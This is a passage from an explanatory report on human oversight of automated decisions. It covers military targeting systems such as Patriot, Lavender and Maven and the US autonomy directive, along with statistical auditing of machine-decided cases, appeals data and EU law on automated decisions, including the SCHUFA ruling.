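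The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence, so people did take part in the decision. The inquiry noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied the system's wider record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot batteries faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Mistaking one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets in addition to the nine real ones. The board found that the batteries' procedures were largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not occur, and it recommended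 more operator involvement and control. The Tornado case suggests that adding a person helps only if they have the time and information to disagree with the system.

### Lavender

The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, is press testimony. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that Lavender scored almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

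According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. They also said that the cut-off changed, and that when commanders wanted more targets, a broader definition of a militant included police officers and civil defence workers. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

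If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. A sample of several hundred is large enough to make 90% a fair estimate, but only for the cut-off in use when staff took the sample. If a lower cut-off added another 10,000 people, of whom 60% were militants, the accuracy of the whole list would fall only from 90% to 84%, but the number of people wrongly marked would more than double, from 3,700 to 7,700.

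The 20-second check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a wrongly marked man. At that pace, checking all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each name would take more than 6,000 hours.

The Israeli army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Israel has not published the records that could settle the disagreement. Besides the threshold, the number of deaths depended on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. The officers said their superiors allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant.

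### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video and now combines many kinds of data on a digital map. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command used the system by March 2026 and that a policy memo gave it stable long-term funding.

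Public evidence of Maven's accuracy is limited and comes from the press. In 2024, Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reported that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. The current version is probably better, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures for it.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. The higher rate is one target every 17 seconds, but many people share the work, so it doesn't show how long anyone spends on each. The military would need about 104 people working eight-hour shifts each day to give every target ten minutes of one person's attention. Manson worries that staff are losing the ability to check the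 basis for a commander's decision, even if the commander still makes it.

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed they used AI tools to manage the data. The number of strikes in a day is not a measure of the quality of the review, because planners may have examined some of the targets long before the war.

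On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Claude model reportedly ran within Maven, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

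The Pentagon has not released its official account of the Iran school strike. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Newsweek found that the findings were still unpublished in late November.

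The public therefore does not know whether software nominated the school as a target, what score it gave if it did, what a reviewer saw, or how long the review took. If the outdated label was the main cause, a stricter threshold would not have saved the school. Software can assign 99% confidence to a match with a listed building even when the list is wrong, and a reviewer who consults the same list will agree with the software. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need evidence that doesn't come from the list, such as a recent photograph of children in the playground.

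Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI identifies targets and shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Legal experts speaking to CNN had similarly asked when and how often a person needs to take part, in a story that ABC 17 News carried.

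### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that the people who command and operate weapons with autonomous functions must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". It does define different kinds of weapon, according to who selects the target:

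| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or a "specific target group" | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Required, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further action by an operator | Required, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

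Where review is required, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

Target recognition that only produces cues belongs in the first row. The definition allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, identify and prioritise possible targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. It doesn't set a minimum time for that decision or specify what the operator must know about the target, so an officer who looked at each name for 20 seconds would still formally have selected it.

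The directive explains how officials may approve an autonomous weapon, which the Department of Defense defines as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This wording does not support a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that there have been no reports of the United States fielding such weapons for attack, but that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so.

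The directive contains a form of deferral. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The directive has no matching rule for when target identification is uncertain, so whether the weapon stops or seeks input in that case depends on the confidence threshold someone has chosen.

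Testing is meant to make that choice sound. The Department of Defense requires tests under realistic conditions, including against enemies who try to fool the system, and further tests after software changes. The directive does not set a maximum error rate. It makes one official responsible for research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it defines reducing failures as bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest level possible. Somebody therefore has to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

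An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. The text does not specify whether a lower confidence threshold counts as a substantial difference. In the example above, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one produces ten times as many false cues, with no change to the recognition software.

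The directive also has two gaps. It does not require senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks, though they must still pass testing. Patriot's defence against missiles fits that description. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, so it seems to fall outside the rules, even though it may do more than any missile's software to determine what gets hit. Just Security expects this problem to grow as AI takes over more of the steps before and after a weapon is fired.

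### Approving a threshold in advance

Suppose a commander sends drones into an area ten kilometres square for two hours. She approves a threshold of 0.95 for "tank", and the drones attack anything that scores above it. Nobody looks at the individual vehicles. Has she exercised the judgment the directive requires?

It is fairly clear that she has not selected the targets herself. A "specific target group" means, for example, a particular formation of tanks. The Department of Defense states that a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, does not qualify. A threshold describes a general class, such as everything that looks enough like a tank. The drones are therefore autonomous weapons and need senior review, however carefully she chose the threshold.

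It is less clear whether approving the threshold counts as an "appropriate" level of judgment. On the permissive reading it can, because the requirement applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those that select targets with no further human action. If the requirement demanded a human decision about each target, the directive would contain a procedure for approving weapons that its own policy prohibited. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at a government symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The newspaper described the department as interpreting its policy to allow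 human judgment in place of human beings.

A practical argument also supports this reading. A commander who plans calmly, studies the test results and limits the area and time may exercise better judgment than an operator with seconds to accept or reject a cue. The Patriot crew's decision concerned one particular aircraft and was still wrong.

On the stricter reading, judgment "over the use of force" has to include the circumstances in which it is used. The threshold sets how closely an object must resemble a tank, but it does not account for a crew that is trying to surrender or an ambulance that has stopped beside the tank. The commander also does not know how many of the drones' choices will be wrong, because that depends on how many real tanks are in the area. The same threshold can give 22% false targets in one place and 74% in another. If she approves the threshold without knowing this,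 she has not really decided what risk to accept.

Just Security gives an example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Because the commander's decision was about a formation that no longer exists, it is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, or whether she would be responsible if the drones then attacked something unlawfully.

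The text favours the permissive reading, but with conditions. The Department of Defense requires commanders and operators to understand a system's limits under realistic conditions, and anyone who authorises its use must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Approval in advance can meet that standard if the commander knows how often the software errs in conditions like these, and if the limits on time and area are tight enough that the conditions are likely to hold. It would be hard to defend a threshold that a contractor set months earlier and the commander never saw. (Philosophers have their own tests for whether a person is in control of a machine, which may give a different answer.)

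### Rules under revision

These questions may soon have new answers, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public statement of American policy. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that text as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

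*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role in designating targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post about the same report by the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets the change as a move from humans approving each strike beforehand to humans supervising strikes that AI initiates, with the power to veto them. That would be a large change, because a strike would then go ahead when a commander is busy or unsure, instead of waiting for her approval.

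The doctrine is not public, so this interpretation is tentative. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) provides some official confirmation that the joint doctrine has changed. It reports that the service's targeting manual, released on 1 May, incorporates updates from the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing harm to civilians. The newsletter's summary of that manual does not mention AI, although its description of a manual on weapons of mass destruction does.

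The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, Liang reports. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. People would have to be able to supervise and stop weapons, which would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The military would also have to log failures and near misses. These records could show investigators what threshold was in force and what fell above and below it, information that outsiders lack in the Minab case.

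The bill still does not define human judgment, as NOTUS points out. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind. When the committees finished their drafts in June, it was uncertain whether the final law would include the Senate's language.

Any of these rules would need people to carry them out. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, according to an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February, and that a council meant to coordinate the work did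 not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Senate bill would give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. That cut would make it harder for the office to check the error rates that commanders rely on when they approve a threshold.

International rules are further off. In 2023 the United Nations called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Government experts have continued to discuss a draft, but by July 2026 they had not agreed on one, partly because countries disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, according to Just Security. Even close allies use different standards. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" where the United States asks for "human judgment", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Oversight could mean watching a system and stepping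 in when something looks wrong, while judgment suggests making a decision. The word "appropriate" lets each country decide how much of either is enough.

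## Checking the cases that the machine decided alone

Reviewers in a deferral system correct only the answers the software is unsure about. If the software confidently clears the mammogram of a woman who has cancer, the hospital records a normal result. The mistake may come to light if she returns with a lump, but many kinds of error are never discovered unless someone checks for them.

This also skews the data for the next version of the router. Pesenti and colleagues showed that a rare class can make up several times its normal share of the human answers that developers collect for retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the right one, even if its decisions have no effect on the people being judged.

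Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, using a simulation in which a language model answers questions and a router sends some of them to an expert. The router had to learn how accurate the model was at each level of confidence, but it received the right answer only for questions it deferred. One version relied on the model's average accuracy so far. If the model happened to do well on the first few questions at some level, the router stopped deferring questions at that level and so never corrected its estimate. In 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each on one set of mathematics problems, this router deferred between 15% and 31% of the time, depending on luck. Its total loss exceeded that of the best possible rule by between 11 and 10,658, and the runs that deferred least usually did worst.

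Their own router uses the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows for the model at each level, so it keeps deferring until the evidence supports stopping. The average extra cost on those problems fell from 1,141 to 299. But this router also stops checking a level once the evidence is strong enough, and the method assumes that the model's accuracy never changes. If the questions later became harder, the router might not detect the drop in accuracy. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) describes a method that avoids this by tossing a weighted coin for every case and sending the case to a human on heads, however confident the model is.

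### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him on bail. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them, perhaps after noticing something in the courtroom that isn't in any file. An algorithm that predicts well for them may therefore do badly on the defendants she kept in jail.

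A partial solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 that the algorithm rates as riskiest. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the 70 whom the strict judge released, all of which are on record. The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar defendants, and it can't cover the 10 whom even the lenient judge jailed.

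D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his work for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the software would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. When an officer refused one that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. If officers refused 80 applications that the software would have approved, anywhere from 0 to 80 of those applicants might have defaulted. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial with two groups of officers can narrow this range, because some officers approve applicants whom others refuse, but it can't reduce the range to a single number.

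In a deferral system, answers are missing mostly for the cases that the machine decided. Missing outcomes can badly degrade a learning-to-defer method. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child-welfare hotline where outcomes were known only for reports that staff chose to investigate. Every method that learned from outcomes got worse, and the drop was particularly large for the learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues.

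*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers from such records by making two assumptions. The first is that nothing outside the records influenced both the outcomes and which of them became known, and the second is that every kind of case had some chance of a known outcome. Analysts usually have to hope that both are true, but a hospital can make them true for its machine-decided cases by choosing some of them at random for a person to check.

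### How many cases to check

A hospital can check the cases its software decided alone by auditing a random sample of them. Suppose radiologists re-read 300 randomly chosen mammograms that the software cleared and find no mistakes. Software that was wrong 1% of the time would get 300 right in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives approximately the same limit. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 300 cases are about as informative for a million decisions as for 100,000.

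For rare errors, 300 cases are too few. If 100 of 100,000 machine decisions are wrong, even a 1% sample has about a 37% chance of containing none of them:

| Cases checked, out of 100,000 | Upper limit on the error rate if none is wrong (95% confidence) | Chance of finding no errors if 100 decisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

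Breast screening is hard to audit because few mammograms show cancer. Radiologists found 14 cancers among the Danish programme's 53,438 low-risk mammograms. If the software had cleared those mammograms by itself, a random 1% audit would have had an 87% chance of including none of the cancers.

### Checking the risky cases more often

Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the cases into groups, such as bands of confidence, and sample at random within each. In risk-weighted sampling, also called importance sampling, a case's chance of selection rises with its estimated chance of being wrong. Either way, they must correct for the unequal chances of selection. If a case had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, an error in it counts as 20 errors in the estimated total.

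In an invented example, auditors check 1,000 of 100,000 machine-decided cases, half of them from a small group near the threshold:

| Group | Cases | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 200 |
| Confident | 90,000 | 500 | 1 | 180 |

The auditors found 11 errors in 1,000 cases, but they deliberately checked more of the risky cases, so 1.1% overstates the overall error rate. The corrected estimate is 380 errors in 100,000 cases, or 0.38%. Nearly half of that comes from a single error the machine made with confidence, and without it the estimate would have been 0.2%.

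Inaccurate confidence scores from the model make the audit less efficient, but they don't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the scores only sort the cases into groups, while the random choice within each group and the weights make the estimate valid.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, used simulations to measure how much less checking could be needed. One dataset, from a company's records, had 342,035 decisions, of which 0.44% were wrong. With 500 checked cases, stratifying reduced the average squared error of the estimate by a factor of 2.6 compared with plain random sampling. Risk-weighting reduced it by a factor of 4.2, and the two together by 6.3. With both methods, 500 cases therefore gave about the same accuracy as 3,200 chosen purely at random. The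 gains depend on the quality of the risk scores. On a small set of breast tumour records, risk-weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

The risk scores used to audit a router usually come from the same model that made the decisions, so the model's confident mistakes are among the cases least likely to be checked. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) deals with a similar problem in checking dataset labels by dividing the sample. It assigns some checks where they should be most informative and spreads the rest over the groups according to how many unchecked records each has left.

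Weighting cannot correct for kinds of cases whose outcomes have no chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections therefore fail when human decisions determine which outcomes become known, because people consistently reject some kinds of cases. It suggests trusting the human judgment wherever experts consistently agree. That can't help with cases the machine decided alone, because no human judged them.

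### Discarded documents and random tax audits

Lawyers already check the documents that software rejects. In a large lawsuit, each side must search its files for relevant documents, and software often decides which ones a person will read. The rest are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. The court's opinion in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* explains that lawyers estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set, as the plaintiffs in that case proposed. A 2023 order in *O2COOL v. Deal Genius* required a company to run such a test on documents that its search terms had missed.

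A low elusion rate can be misleading. If 0.5% of a null set of 90,000 documents is relevant, the search missed 450 relevant documents. It caught 96% of the relevant documents if it found 10,000 of them, but only 53% if it found 500. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, therefore bases the sample size partly on how many relevant documents the search found, instead of using a fixed number.

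The human decisions need checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can make a search look more complete than it is, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for review software, also recommends a test that samples from all the documents. Similarly, a hospital that audits only the cleared mammograms won't discover the cancers that its radiologists overlooked in the deferred ones.

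Tax authorities also need random checks, because audits of suspicious returns can't show how much tax people avoid on returns that look normal. The American tax authority, the IRS, randomly selected about 46,000 returns for review between 2001 and 2004, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. It included extra returns from people with high incomes so it could draw conclusions about them separately. The IRS still uses random audits in its estimate of unpaid tax, which GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of what people and companies owed.

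Even in these audits, examiners miss things. The IRS corrects for this statistically, and GAO reports that the correction nearly doubles the audit-based figure. A hospital would likewise have to allow for cancers that the auditing radiologist misses.

GAO also found that the IRS had piloted an AI method of choosing taxpayers for audits without documenting some of its key components. Such gaps matter for statistics as well as accountability, because analysts can't calculate the weights without knowing each return's chance of selection.

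### Appeals

The alternative to a random audit is human-initiated review, in which a case is checked because someone asked for it. The request may come from a person affected by the decision, who in some places has a legal right to contest it, or from a reviewer who is free to pull any case.

Appeals and random samples can give very different results for the same decisions, as the example of American health insurers shows. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health insurance mainly to older people, often require doctors to get approval before treatment. Staff and outside contractors are involved in these decisions as well as software, so they are only a rough guide to machine decisions. However, figures for 2019 are available from both appeals and a random sample.

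Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' prior authorization refusals in 2019, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Investigators for the health department's inspector general took a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the government-run plan would probably have approved them (HHS OIG, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*).

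The overturn rate of 80% is therefore about six times the error rate in the random sample. The appeals also missed many of the errors. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong by the inspector general's standard, but people appealed only 75. Even if every appeal had concerned a wrong refusal, 55 wrong refusals would have gone unchallenged. (A sample of 250 is small, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 90 in 1,000, but that is still more than 75.)

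An overturn rate differs from the error rate mainly because people choose whether to appeal. In an invented example, two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests and are wrong about 100 of them. The first has such a tedious appeals process that only 20 people complete it, 18 of whom are right, so its overturn rate is 90%. The second makes appealing easy and gets 200 appeals, 80 of them justified, so its overturn rate is 40%. The second insurer's lower overturn rate makes it look more accurate, although both made the same number of errors. It also corrects far more of them.

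The reviewer may also have different information or incentives from the original decision-maker. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that an appeal can succeed because the first request lacked a document, which is not necessarily the insurer's mistake. In 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% and 43% in two other insurance markets. One suggested reason is that Medicare Advantage refusals automatically go to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds them, which may encourage insurers to review appeals more carefully.

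Overturn rates can still help reviewers choose which decisions to check. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that in June 2024, insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities, but patients and doctors had appealed only 18% of all such refusals. For inpatient rehabilitation, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports an overturn rate of 43% overall, ranging from 14% to 86% between insurers. A 95% overturn rate is a good reason to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, though it doesn't show that 95% of all refusals were wrong.

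Online platforms handle appeals on a much larger scale. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body, which needs to see the evidence. According to the Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in most disputes about suspended accounts.

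### Errors that nobody complains about

Appeals also mostly reveal wrong refusals, not wrong approvals. Someone whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment knows about the refusal and has a reason to object. A woman whose mammogram is wrongly reported as normal doesn't know about the error, and a fraudster whose purchase the software approved will not report it. Appeals therefore do little to check a router that mainly clears cases, as in breast screening. A random audit covers both kinds of error.

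Reviewers who can pull any case are better than random audits at finding errors with a common cause. Suppose a badly adjusted X-ray machine at one clinic leads the software to clear 50 abnormal scans out of 100,000. A random 1% audit has a 61% chance of missing all 50, and if it does catch one, the auditor may take it for an isolated mistake. A radiologist who hears that two patients from that clinic have fallen ill can pull all of the clinic's scans. But she needs a reason to be suspicious, and her findings can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because she chose cases she already suspected.

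### Auditors who see the machine's answer

An audit is much less useful if the auditor tends to agree with whatever the software decided. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found no such effect in its most experienced readers. They rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable with or without a false warning from the AI, while for inexperienced readers the number fell from 19 to 7 with the warning. But with so few readings, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts.

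Anchoring of this kind weakens the statistics. If auditors notice only half of the errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the error rate below 2% instead of 1%. If they notice a quarter, the limit is 4%. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* also mentions the opposite bias, in which people reject what an algorithm suggests. An auditor with this bias might find mistakes that aren't there.

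The obvious remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the auditor has recorded her own. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) did this when checking an AI system that had searched 19,405 research papers for prediction models that use legally regulated kinds of data. A reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 papers without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. Based on the results, the researchers cut one of the AI's main counts to 42% of its original value.

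Hiding the software's answer isn't enough if the auditor knows that the software cleared every case in the pile. A hospital could put the audit cases, unmarked, among the deferred ones. This would also give radiologists a more ordinary mix of images, which may help with the skew that Pesenti and colleagues found. The hospital could add a few old scans with known cancers and measure how many of them the auditors miss.

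### Decisions that cannot be undone

A later review can often repair the damage. A platform can restore a removed post, and an insurer can approve a treatment it had denied, although KFF notes that the delay may harm the patient. But if software selects the wrong target and a missile hits it, an audit can only protect people in later cases. The same is true if a missed cancer has spread by the time anyone looks at the images again.

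If auditors check a random 1% of decisions, the software will make about 100 errors, on average, up to and including the first one they check. This is true whether it is wrong once in a hundred cases or once in ten thousand, because rarer errors take longer to find but also accumulate more slowly. If auditors check 10%, the average falls to 10 errors. A platform may accept 100 wrongly removed posts before discovering a fault, but a military could hardly accept 100 strikes on the wrong people.

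In medicine, a prompt audit can help the patients it happens to select, because a radiologist who re-reads a cleared mammogram within a few days can still recall the woman. Waiting for interval cancers to appear takes years and doesn't help the women who develop them. A hospital can also test the software before letting it decide any cases, as the Spanish screening study did.

A check on a military strike protects the people in danger only if it happens before the weapon is fired. If people checked a random 1% of targets in advance, the other 99% would be protected only by what the military learned from that sample. A commander who wants a person to catch each mistake therefore has to have every target checked.

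## What the law counts as the decision

People in the EU and Britain who object to a machine's decision about them can often ask for a human to review it. That right covers only certain automated decisions, so it matters what the law counts as the decision. In a deferral system, the decision could be the score, the choice of whether to defer to a human, or the final answer.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

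The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. An automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. A hospital that let software clear mammograms on its own would probably have to meet one of those conditions.

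*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under European regulators' 2017 guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involved just accepts whatever the software produced. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Draft Dutch guidance adds that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

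In a deferral system, Article 22 seems to cover machine-decided cases with serious consequences, but not deferred cases that an official really decides. The article does not mention the step that assigns each case to the machine or the official.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. Each score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong.

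SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection commissioner took no action against the company, so OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

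In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22. The score counted as a "decision" because the word is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was automatic, and it had a significant effect because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

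The CJEU also considered what would happen if the score counted only as a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not be the decision-maker. The bank might have to explain it but generally wouldn't have the information needed to do so. OQ would lose her protection only because two companies had divided the work.

The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. A company therefore needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions before it makes its first automated decision.

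This ruling matters for routers because it treats a step before the bank's formal refusal as a decision. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score would not be a decision if banks gave it little weight. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, notes that the court left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

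### Rulings since SCHUFA

German courts soon reached different results. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which the regional court in Bamberg inferred from bank letters and the score's commercial use that the score clearly determined lending decisions. The court accepted that a score could determine a decision without being the only reason for it.

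Nine days later, another regional court, LG München II, dismissed a claim in its *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025). The court held that a company need not explain the logic of its scoring if there is no Article 22 decision, and that the company could also rely on trade secrecy. Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) rejected the trade-secret defence and required an explanation of which data affected the score, how, and with what weight.

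The CJEU had already ruled on trade secrets that February, in case C-203/22. Rijo reports that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must take any claim of secrecy to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden court found in November 2025 that SCHUFA had not properly explained a score of 85.96% to someone whose loan application failed.

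Authorities have also applied Article 22 outside banking. A decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025) upheld a complaint against an Austrian credit agency in a case that also involved an energy company. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automatic credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

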